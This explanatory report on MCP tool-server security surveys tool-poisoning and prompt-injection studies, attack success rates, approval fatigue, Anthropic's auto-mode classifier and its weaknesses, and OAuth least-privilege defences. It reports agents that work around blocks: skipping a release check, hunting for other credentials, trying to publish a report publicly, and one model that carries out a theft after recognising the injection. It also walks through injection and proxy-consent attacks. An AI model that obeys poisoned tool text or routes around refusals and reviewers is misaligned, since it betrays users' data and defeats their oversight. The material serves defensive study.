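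*Trivial Trojans* (Croce and South, 2025) shows how little skill a cross-server attack can require. Croce and South added fewer than 25 lines of code to the example weather server from Anthropic's documentation. These lines added a tool that sent data to a free public web address and a ready-made prompt for personalised weather advice. The prompt included a check of the user's bank balance, supposedly to help choose between a taxi and public transport.

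One of the researchers then acted as the user in Claude Desktop, which was also connected to their real Monzo bank account. When they selected the weather prompt, the model read their balance through the bank's server and passed it and their location to the weather server's new tool. The whole project took less than two hours.

The attack sent the stolen data out through the weather server's own tool, unlike the WhatsApp demonstration, so inspecting what went to that server could have exposed the theft. Claude Desktop also asked for approval before each call. The researcher approved every call, so the test does not show how many ordinary users would have done the same. The attack worked only if the user had already connected a bank account and the bank's access token was valid at the time.

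### How often models followed poisoned descriptions in 2025

In MCPTox, a broader measurement, Wang and colleagues wrote 1,348 attacks using the tool lists of 45 real servers, which had 353 tools in total. In each test, they added a poisoned tool to the list, gave the model a harmless request and recorded which call it produced. They counted an attack as successful only if the model chose a legitimate tool to carry out the malicious action. If the model tried to call the poisoned tool instead, they counted the attack as a failure, even though it had clearly influenced the model.

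Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5%, and OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest at 72.8%. Tampering with the arguments of a tool call the user wanted worked best, at 46.7%. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases.

Turning on a model's reasoning mode made it more vulnerable. Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 23.7% to 58.5%. Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models were often more vulnerable because they followed instructions better. That was a fair conclusion about the models they tested, but it has not held up as a general rule.

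### Attacks in which every server is honest

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who cannot tamper with any server, host or model. The attacker only publishes text, for example on a web page, and waits for someone's agent to read it. A successful attack uses three kinds of legitimate tool: one that brings in the attacker's text, one that reads private data and one that sends that data out. Similar attacks have reached private data through public GitHub repositories.

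The researchers collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 public servers and used a language model, manual review and live tests to identify what the tools could do. They confirmed that 1,062 tools (8.7%) could perform at least one of the three steps. These tools came from 370 servers (27.2%). A mail server has to read and send mail to be useful, so having such a tool does not make a server defective. Only two servers offered all three abilities. The danger comes mostly from combining servers, so vetting them one by one can miss it.

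The team assembled ten chains of three tools and ran each one ten times in Cursor, with approval prompts turned off. Only 36 of the 100 runs leaked data, but nine of the ten chains did so at least once. Chains leaked data more often when their tools had related purposes. The chain that never leaked data combined tools for web scraping, work plans and a catalogue of music collections.

A further test ran one common chain (fetch a web page, read a file, send an email) on several models and five hosts. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the file in 53 of 75 runs and DeepSeek R1 in 45 of 60. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted in all 75 of their runs. Each model's results were usually similar across hosts, so resistance seemed to depend mainly on the model.

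### Results from 2026

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPSECBENCH*, tested 17 types of attack, 15 times each, on three platforms. The rows most relevant to benign servers are these:

| Attack | Claude Desktop (Opus 4.5) | OpenAI (GPT-4.1) | Cursor (default model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Post-approval change | 93.3% | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| Influence on another server's tool | 20% | 53.3% | 6.7% |
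| Injection through outside data | 33.3% | 0% | 26.7% |

The OpenAI platform's zero for outside data does not show resistance, since the model never refused that attack either. The 100% figures may reflect a broad definition of success, because Yang and colleagues count any violation of their formal rules for secure MCP. Those rules require that every tool that runs is verified and that its response breaks no safety constraint, so running an unverified tool is a violation even if nobody steals anything. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* raises the related concern that an evaluation can be fully reproducible and still define its outcome partly by the label on the test.

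Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, addressed this problem by running the tools and distinguishing degrees of harm. They combined 18 models with 12 frameworks (libraries and interfaces for building agents) and tried 45 attack scenarios on each combination. A separate server recorded whether stolen data arrived.

The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of tests. In about two-thirds of these successes, the only evidence was that the model had issued the attacker's call. Another 23% of successes included contact with the attacker's server, and 12.1% ended in the verified theft of a secret. Verified theft therefore occurred in under 3% of all tests, which is much less alarming than the overall success rate but still a serious risk for someone whose agent reads many descriptions.

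Attack success rates varied widely between models, from 49.7% against Amazon's Nova Pro to 1.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.4% against Claude Fable 5. Two of the most capable models were among the least vulnerable, contrary to the pattern in MCPTox. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the text as a prompt injection but carried out the theft anyway.

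A code review found no intentional defence against tool poisoning in any of the twelve frameworks. Attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time in nine of them. Pydantic AI did better because it rejects duplicate tool names, and AG2 did better because of limits on how it runs tools. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four vendors, who rejected all of them. As in the dispute between OX Security and Anthropic, the maintainers of a shared component expected someone else to provide the protection.

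The low rates for the best models are progress, but they do not show that users of those models can safely connect any server. The 45 scenarios were fixed in advance, whereas an attacker could revise a tool description until it worked on a chosen model. The rates also apply only after a user has connected a hostile server. *Log-To-Leak* (2026), a study of injections through tool descriptions, acknowledges that reviewing servers at installation, confirming each call or restricting network access could all reduce an attacker's reach.

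### Is this ordinary supply-chain risk?

These risks are arguably not specific to AI. Developers have long installed packages from strangers, and some of those packages have been malicious. Invariant likens changes made after approval to harmful code that authors add to Python Package Index packages after release. Gaire and colleagues draw the same parallel with npm, which distributes JavaScript packages, and with browser extensions. Abuse of those systems eventually led their operators to adopt stronger signing and publisher checks.

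The objection is largely right about local servers. Running the weather package without a sandbox carries the same risk as running any other untrusted program, and many of the same remedies apply.

It is much weaker for remote servers. The hosted weather server runs no code on the user's machine and holds no password for the mailbox. Its author can still redirect the user's email by writing a misleading description, because the model reads that description while deciding how to use the mail server. This would not work in ordinary software. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes a similar point about MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, where an analyst would have to file tool poisoning under supply-chain compromise even though it works in an entirely different way.

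Attacks through text resemble SQL injection, so Shen and colleagues go too far when they say that these attacks have no direct equivalent in classical software security. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and a badly written program runs it with its own authority. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the program's command and the user's data to the database separately. A language model reads instructions and data in the same context, and so far training has only made it less likely to confuse them.

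The comparison with package registries does not hold when the attacker is an outsider. Signatures and code reviews can help a user avoid a malicious package, but every package in the parasitic chains was genuine.

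## The second assumption: hosts enforce oversight

The specification cannot enforce user consent, so oversight depends on the host's code and the user's attention. It rests on six premises:

- The host asks before the model acts.
- The prompt shows what will happen.
- The user reads the prompt and understands it.
- A refusal binds the agent.
- An approval lapses when the server changes.
- The host's own settings are intact, so nobody else has altered when it asks or what it blocks.

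One premise can fail while the others hold. For example, a host might show an accurate and complete prompt to someone who approves it without reading it.

### Whether the host asks

Many MCP implementations ask the user to approve an action before it goes ahead, but the NSA found that some do not support codifying such approvals. Users can often turn the prompts off. The most detailed figures on this are for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs commands on the user's machine and can connect to MCP servers.

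According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions start in a "bypass permissions" mode, which skips permission prompts. Sixty-two percent of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can start almost any program on the computer.

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written at least one allow-rule for shell commands, which lets any command that fits a pattern run without a prompt. A rule that covers only a project's tests is fairly narrow, but 5% of users (apparently of all active users) allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. Anthropic treats the two as essentially equivalent because a Python program can also delete or send files. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

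Coding agents can produce dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day, so people who use an assistant for mail and weather might turn off fewer prompts. The figures still show that a host can have a working consent dialog that many of its users rarely see.

Anthropic has since changed the default. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans start in "auto mode", in which a model called a classifier reviews actions in place of the user and allows or blocks each one. In October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week.

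### What the prompt shows

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven hosts, which it calls clients, in tests run in November 2025. The researchers connected each host to a malicious server and made a harmless request, such as adding 12 and 12. They used four poisoned tool descriptions, meant to make the model read private files, log the user's activity, create a deceptive link or run a script from the internet. They graded each outcome as safe, partial or unsafe, and separately assessed the hosts' security features.

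| Host | Outcomes of the four attacks | Checks tool descriptions | Shows the call's arguments | Warns about risky actions | Keeps audit logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | 3 safe, 1 partial | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Cursor | 4 unsafe | No | Poorly | No | No |
| Cline | 3 safe, 1 unsafe | Partly | Well | Yes | Yes |
| Continue | 3 safe, 1 partial | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
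| Gemini CLI | 3 safe, 1 partial | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unknown |
| Claude Code | 3 safe, 1 partial | No | Partly | Partly | Unknown |
| LangFlow | 1 safe, 3 partial | No | Poorly | Partly | No |

None of the seven hosts systematically checked tool descriptions before passing them to the model, and five did not check them at all. Only Cline received the top grade for showing arguments. That grade may be generous, because Huang and colleagues also write that both Cline and Claude Desktop made users scroll sideways to see long values. In the file-reading attack, which closely followed Invariant's number-adding tool, the stolen text was in an argument beyond the visible part of the dialog.

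The safe outcomes in the table are weaker evidence of host oversight than they appear. The file-reading attack failed in Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue because the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to follow the description. That refusal is useful protection, but the hosts do not enforce it. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the deceptive-link test because they run in a text terminal, where the link could not be clickable.

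Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model. Claude Desktop and Claude Code both used Sonnet 4.5, but Claude Desktop resisted the file-reading attack fully and Claude Code only partly, which gives the conclusion some support. However, Cursor used several models under its default settings, LangFlow used Claude Opus 4 and Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so comparing the hosts cannot separate the effect of the host from that of the model. The unsafe results for running a remote script are also hard to interpret, because Cursor and Cline ran it only after explicit instruction.

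Huang and colleagues also did not assess a basic question of consent, whether the host blocks every call until the user approves it. They did not test sandboxing either, relying instead on documentation.

Even a dialog that shows every argument may not show what the command will do. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, gave Claude Code harmless tasks in which the user had already approved one exact command for saving changes to a project. Wang set up the project so that saving also ran a script that included other edited files. In 9 of 20 runs (45%), the approved command saved an edit that the user had not meant to include. This rate applies only to a project built to expose the problem, and with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is 26% to 66%.

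Prompts for remote servers have a similar gap, because the host cannot show what a server's author will do with the text it sends.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in when people have answered so many prompts that they stop examining what they approve. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

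A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and an attentive user would approve nearly all of those. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, which suggests that they do engage with some requests. But people can reject a plan because they dislike the design or have changed their minds, so the gap between the 3% and 39% rejection rates does not directly measure attention to danger.

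An experiment with planted commands provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

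The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). The classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers rejected only six that the classifier allowed, so 110 got past both. Blocking every command that either the testers or the classifier rejected would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest in other ways. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even at the start. Users might still approve most dangerous commands if the host asked less often. The experiment does not show whether testers failed to read the prompt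 or read it without recognising the danger.

The 13.6% figure may not apply to ordinary users. The testers were working outside their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. Someone whose own company's database is at stake may look more carefully. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study cannot show whether people improve after a mistake or whether a few testers would have caught most such commands.

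The comparison with the classifier has further weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). The test would have favoured the classifier if the planted commands resembled those Anthropic's engineers had in mind when they wrote its rules. The results also omit how often each side would have rejected a harmless command, so a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%.

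Even so, these biases would have to be very large to account for the full gap of 75 percentage points. The classifier is probably better than a typical user at catching obviously dangerous commands in the middle of a long session. The study provides much less evidence about how well a careful engineer reviews one important change.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each and how clearly the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and the sample included only flagged sessions.

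### How automated review works

In Anthropic's description of an earlier version of auto mode, an action goes through these steps:

1. The host lets some actions through without review. They include reading files, searching, editing files inside the project folder and anything that a narrow allow-rule covers. The host sets aside rules broad enough to permit almost any program.
2. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to external tools. A fast first stage gives a single yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt.
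3. If the first stage objects, a second stage considers the same action again and reasons step by step before deciding.
4. If the second stage also objects, the host blocks the action and gives the agent the reason, so that it can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the host stops the agent and asks the user. If there is no user to ask, it ends the process.

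A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them. If a result looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning but still passes the result on.

The classifier follows more than twenty default rules on what to block, including destroying data, sending it to unapproved places and disabling security logs. By default it trusts only the project's code repository, but users can add other trusted services. Anthropic has since added "hard denies", which are actions the classifier is never supposed to approve, such as sending secrets outside. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

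The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The host removes the agent's explanations, because the agent might argue persuasively for a bad action. It also removes tool results, where an attacker's text is most likely to appear. Anthropic found that including both made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised.

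The second stage makes auto mode block far fewer harmless actions, but also miss more of the actions it should block. In tests on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, it reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real overeager actions, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, the share missed rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

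In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as permitted by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic's engineers tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

### What changes when a model replaces the person

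The classifier is not subject to fatigue, and in the tester study its block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. It can also connect actions that a person sees separately. If the agent writes a script and runs it ten minutes later, the second prompt may show only the script's name, but the classifier is instructed to evaluate what the script does. This partly addresses the problem of prompts that do not show what will happen.

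But automated review does not provide the consent that the specification describes, in which the user understands and agrees to each action. The classifier predicts what the user would allow, and the user agrees only to rely on its predictions. Anthropic considers this a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permissions, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. It still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

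The reviewer is also exposed to untrusted text. The probe reads tool results directly, so an attacker can try to write an injection it does not recognise. The classifier never sees those results, but it reads the arguments of each call, and a misled model can copy untrusted text into them. Human reviewers differ from one another, but thousands of people use the same classifier, and an attacker can practise against it.

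Hiding tool results from the classifier can also make attacks harder to detect. In the earlier example, a false rule in the weather tool's description led the model to email the contract to the attacker's address. If the user's request included the colleague's address, the classifier can detect the mismatch. If the request gave only a name, the classifier may be unable to determine whether the address came from the contact list or from a false tool description. Anthropic acknowledges this general weakness and accepts it in return for better resistance to injection.

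Two outside organisations tested auto mode at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, measured how often the classifier missed synthetic attacks. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so the 7% figure does not estimate the miss rate in everyday use.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injections against coding agents in July 2026. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. This is limited evidence for the classifier, because the success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% in bypass mode, without auto mode's safeguards. Most of the resistance in this test must have come from the models themselves.

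The same tests included Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automated review. This reduction of about two-thirds is clearer evidence that automated review can help when the underlying model is more vulnerable. OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

### Refusals that the agent works around

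When the user or the classifier rejects a call, the host can decline to send it. This blocks that call, but the agent still has its task and may look for another way to finish it.

Anthropic gives examples of agents that tried to get around obstacles without being instructed to by an attacker. One agent failed a check before releasing software and tried again with an option that skipped the check. Another could not log in to a service and began searching the machine for other credentials. In a third case, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

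Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) studied this behaviour more systematically in *Permission Denied*. They ran twelve combinations of a model and its coding agent software on 89 tasks, first with no restrictions and then under limits that the operating system enforced. The strictest version restricted which network addresses the agent could reach, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. The researchers did not tell the agents about the limits, so each agent discovered one only when an action failed.

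Some agents tried the blocked action again, some looked for another route and some gave up. Most of the additional failures came from agents that ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer, and few from agents that stopped early. The agents had nobody to ask, which may have encouraged them to continue.

Looking for another route is often legitimate. Of the 89 tasks, 82 still had a solution within the limits, but 32 of those required an alternative because the benchmark's standard solution no longer worked. The limits in Davidovich and colleagues' study also applied to every program that an agent started, so an agent could not evade them by launching another program. Clicking "deny" does not block other routes in this way. If the user stops the assistant from emailing a document, the assistant can still send the same text through the weather server unless something else prevents it.

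When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. A misled model could ignore it. The limits of three consecutive and twenty total blocks are firmer because the host's code counts them, but they still allow several attempts. If the classifier missed each attempt independently 17% of the time, at least one of three would succeed in about 43% of cases. The real figure is probably lower, since a classifier that blocks one attempt is likely to block similar ones.

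### Approvals that outlast what the user approved

The NSA's warning about approved servers that change without a new prompt also applies to a local server's configuration entry. Forkast describes a flaw in Cursor (CVE-2025-54136) that let an attacker add a harmless MCP configuration to a shared project, wait for the user to approve it, and then replace it with a malicious one. The attacker did not need to control the original server, because the host did not tie the approval to the exact configuration the user saw.

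A host can make approvals lapse by storing a copy of what the user approved and asking again when anything changes. This is one use of pinning, which ties an approval to a fixed version. Pinning works for a configuration entry or a tool description, but not for a remote server's code, because the host never sees that code and so cannot compare it.

It can also be unclear how long an approval should last. Wang counts it as a failure if Claude Code applies an approval in a later session or extends it to a subagent, a second agent that the first starts to do part of the work. This is Wang's own rule, and the product's interface does not clearly state that approvals have either limit. Users who click "don't ask again" may mean the approval to last for months or only for the current task.

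Automated review relies less on old approvals because the classifier evaluates most consequential calls when they happen. But the classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's calls, so it would not detect a change to a server's description. It could only flag a suspicious-looking call that resulted from the change.

### Tampering with the host's settings

Prompts, allow-rules and automated review depend on settings stored on the user's machine. An attacker who can change those settings may not need to deceive the user or the reviewer.

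Coding agents are especially exposed because they read instruction files from the folder they start in. A common format is `AGENTS.md`, a plain text file where developers explain how to work on a project. Claude Code has its own equivalent, and since September 2026 it has also read `AGENTS.md` when its own file is missing, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026). The agent treats the contents as instructions from the user, so they carry more weight than a tool result normally would.

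On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a malicious file of this kind in a customer's Downloads folder. The text looked like ordinary engineering notes, but it led the coding agent to rewrite its own configuration. This allowed the agent to install malware or hand over its login token, which would let an attacker take over the account. Forever's monitoring software stopped the agent when it tried to install a known malicious package, before any code ran. The researchers later reproduced the attack on Codex and Claude Code.

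Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's machine. The researchers showed that a website could have put it there, since web pages can save files to the Downloads folder without the user's approval. This makes the route plausible but does not show that the attacker used it.

It is also hard to tell how many people are at risk. Forever writes that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder, but the article's summary seems to say instead that half of the companies it measured had employees using such agents at all. Customers of a company that monitors agents are also more likely than most to use them. As KIberblick points out, the article also advertises Forever's product, and the figures are the company's own.

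Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. That is true of reading the file, but a host's developers could defend against the rest of the attack. They could prevent the model from editing the host's own settings, or require approval through a part of the interface the model cannot control. Under auto mode's default rules, the classifier is already supposed to block changes to the agent's permission settings, though it can miss them. Developers could also have the host ask the user before trusting an instruction file in a folder the user has never approved.

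NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* shows that a compromised software library could steer Codex by writing its own instruction file. The file contained instructions to make an unwanted change to the user's program and leave it out of the summary that a human reviewer would read. Google Cloud describes a configuration file for code editors that could lead to an attacker's code being downloaded and run when a user opened the project folder. An analyst confirmed the file was malicious, and Google linked it to a known attacker.

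An attacker can also replace part of the host's software. On 29 October 2026, Cursor discovered a maliciously modified copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in its own extension marketplace. Cursor's *Security notice* states that Anthropic did not develop this version, that it was available for about eleven hours and that at most 5,000 users were affected. The Japanese edition, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, lists two malicious versions, while the English one lists one.

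The extension collected information about the machine and tried to install a backdoor that would give the attacker lasting access. On most machines it lacked the administrator rights that part of the backdoor needed, so the attacker could not have logged in that way. It still sent the machine's details to the attacker and left other components behind. Cursor removed the extension, temporarily shut down the marketplace, changed its keys and worked with a hosting company to take the attacker's server offline.

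A user who read every permission prompt carefully could still have installed this extension, which carried Anthropic's name and came from the editor's own marketplace. Its code could run without a tool call, so neither a consent dialog nor auto mode's classifier would have had anything to review. Uninstalling the extension may not have been enough, because Cursor warned that the components left behind would keep running. It told affected users to remove them separately and replace any credentials that the machine could access.

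## Least privilege: limiting what each server and tool can reach

Consent fails when a host does not ask the user for approval or the user approves the wrong call. Designers can limit the harm from such failures by applying the principle of least privilege, which gives each component only the access its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This reduces the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege.

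Two of the paper's other principles apply to agents. Under "fail-safe defaults", a program has no access until someone grants it. A mistake in such a system usually blocks legitimate work, which people notice quickly. "Complete mediation" requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of systems that remember the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind it may have changed. A host that relies on an approval given days earlier has the same problem.

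### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example of excess privilege. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, a compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The compiler also let users name a file for optional debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

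The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. In Hardy's words, the compiler "serves two masters", and it could not indicate whose authority it was using for a particular write. Checking file names would not have solved this, because the compiler's programmers could not list every sensitive file in advance. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

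Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies an object and permits its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user with no capability for the billing file could not give one to the compiler.

The earlier example of the redirected contract showed that an assistant holding all its user's credentials is in much the same position as the compiler. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), a proposal for checking servers before a host uses them, points out that when such a model decides to call a tool, nothing intervenes before the network request is sent.

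Capabilities would probably help less here than at Tymshare. The compiler's code always distinguished statistics from debugging output and only lacked a way to express the difference. A model, however, infers what to do from a context that an attacker can add to. If it holds a capability for the whole mailbox, a false rule in the weather tool's description can still lead it to use that access for the attacker. A capability to send one document to one colleague would be much safer because it leaves the model few choices. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk relate freedom from such attacks to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence trusted actions.

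### Standing authority and authority for one task

Standing authority is access that a program holds whatever it is doing. The three-server assistant has standing authority over the mailbox if its credentials always let it search, read and send. Task authority covers particular resources and operations for a limited period. To summarise this morning's messages, the assistant needs permission to read a few emails for a few minutes, but not to send any.

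An agent's standing authority grows as the user connects more servers. Shen and colleagues point out that someone who manipulates the agent gains the combined abilities of all its tools. Permissions also accumulate within a server, because developers request more for new features and keep the permissions for features they retire. Agents also increasingly use tools that change something in the outside world. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 agent tools, dated from November 2024 to February 2026, in which the share of usage going to such tools rose from 27% to 65%.

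Privilege is a central concern in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance released around 1 May by the Australian Signals Directorate and co-authored by the NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to an organisation's finances, email and contracts. The organisation reviews these permissions only at deployment. An attacker later compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because they record the actions under a trusted agent's identity.

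The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authoring agencies recommend limiting permissions to the exact resources, operations and periods a job requires. Credentials should expire when the job is complete, and operators should revoke any extra rights for a subtask as soon as it finishes. Like Saltzer and Schroeder, the agencies also warn against relying on old permission checks.

### How access tokens limit an agent

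For remote servers, MCP's authorization rules build on OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a program access part of someone's account without learning their password. The program receives an access token, a piece of data that it attaches to its requests. Each token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as reading mail. Connecting the assistant to the mail server would normally involve these steps:

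1. The client learns from the mail server which authorization server issues its tokens and which scopes to request.
2. The authorization server, which may belong to a separate company, signs the user in and asks them to approve the scopes.
3. If the user agrees, the authorization server issues a token for the mail server.
4. The client sends the token with each call. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, the mail server checks that the token is meant for it and that the scopes permit the operation, then applies any rules of its own.

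If the user has granted read-only access, the mail server will reject any request to send a message, even if the weather server's author has completely misled the model. The mail server enforces this limit, provided it is honest. But the limit applies only to what the assistant can do at the mail server, so it doesn't restrict the weather server's own code.

The Model Context Protocol's best practices recommend starting with a few low-risk scopes and requesting more when the assistant first attempts a privileged operation. But if a server does not indicate which scopes it needs, the client requests every scope the server lists. The maintainers argue that a general-purpose client cannot judge which scopes are necessary, so the user and the authorization server should decide. This is a poor default, because a user connecting a new server may know no more than the client. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's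 principle, the client would start with the smallest useful set.

The process also tends to increase access. When a client requests a new scope, it SHOULD include the scopes it has already requested, to avoid losing earlier permissions. The best practices explain in detail how to add scopes but give no procedure for dropping them after a task, so an assistant that needed to send one email may still be able to send email hours later.

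Each token should also work at only one server. Since June 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) has required clients to name the intended server in both authorization and token requests. An honest mail server then rejects a token issued for the weather server, so the weather server's author cannot reuse that token to read the mailbox.

A related rule bans token passthrough, in which a server accepts a client's token without checking that it was issued for that server, then forwards it unchanged to another service. Suppose an independent developer's mail server relays requests to a mail company's API. If it forwards the assistant's token, the company's logs may show the wrong source for each request, and the client may bypass the server's rate limits. Someone with a stolen token could also use the server to extract data. The developer's server should accept only tokens issued for it and use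 a separate token to call the company's API.

A stolen token is less useful if it expires quickly. GitHub (2025) made its remote server generally available in September 2025 with short-lived credentials that refresh automatically. But the NSA points out that the core MCP specification sets no token lifetime. Expiry also protects less against prompt injection than against theft, because a misled agent's client can keep obtaining new tokens.

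Users can also limit which tools the model receives. In December 2025, GitHub (2025) added a setting that loads individual tools by name. A user who only needs to read files and pull requests can load two tools instead of all 27 in the two groups that contain them. According to GitHub, loading between three and ten popular tools uses about 60–90% less of the model's context than loading the default groups.

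A shorter tool list gives a misled model fewer ways to cause harm, but the token behind it may still permit everything that the missing tools could do. Anyone who steals the token or takes over the server can use that access. According to GitHub (2026), its server hides the tools that an older "classic" token's scopes do not permit. With a newer "fine-grained" token, the server shows every tool, and the API refuses any operation outside the token's permissions. The API's refusal is the stronger protection because it does not depend on which tools the model can see.

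### The attack on proxy servers

Some MCP servers act as proxies for another company's service. For example, a proxy might connect many assistants to a cloud storage provider, using one fixed client ID with the provider for all of them. The proxy also lets new clients register themselves automatically.

The Model Context Protocol maintainers describe how an attacker can exploit this arrangement:

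1. The user connects an assistant through the proxy and approves access on the storage provider's consent page. The provider saves a cookie in the user's browser to record approval for the proxy's client ID.
2. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives the attacker's own web address as the place to send authorization codes.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts an authorization request for this new client.
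4. The user clicks the link. The proxy forwards the request under its usual client ID, so the provider finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
5. The proxy sends an authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token and can now use the storage account through the proxy.

The proxy is a confused deputy because the user approved one client and the attacker exploited that approval through another. Per-client consent stops the attack at step 4. The proxy MUST keep a list of the clients that each user has approved and check it before contacting the provider. The attacker's client is not on the list, so the proxy sends nothing to the attacker unless the user approves the client on the proxy's own consent page, which names the client, the scopes and the address that will receive the code.

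The proxy must also check that the address in each request exactly matches the registered one. That check would not stop this attack by itself, because the attacker registered the address. Per-client consent forces a pause, but a person who has just clicked a malicious link may well approve the page that follows.

### How the rules changed, and what remains optional

*MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) traces the changes across five versions of the specification. The table combines that history with the maintainers' list of changes for July 2026.

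| Version | Main change to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorization framework |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the server for which they want a token |
| November 2025 | Clients can identify themselves through a document at a web address, as a recommended alternative to automatic registration |
| July 2026 | Automatic registration deprecated; clients must tie stored credentials to the authorization server that issued them and check the issuer's name in a response if it is present |

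The July check on the issuer's name addresses "mix-up" attacks. A client may deal with many authorization servers, and an attacker who controls one can try to make the client send that server a code issued by an honest one. The client prevents this by comparing the issuer's name in the response with the name it expected. But the Model Context Protocol only recommends that authorization servers include the name, so the check gives no protection when an honest server leaves it out.

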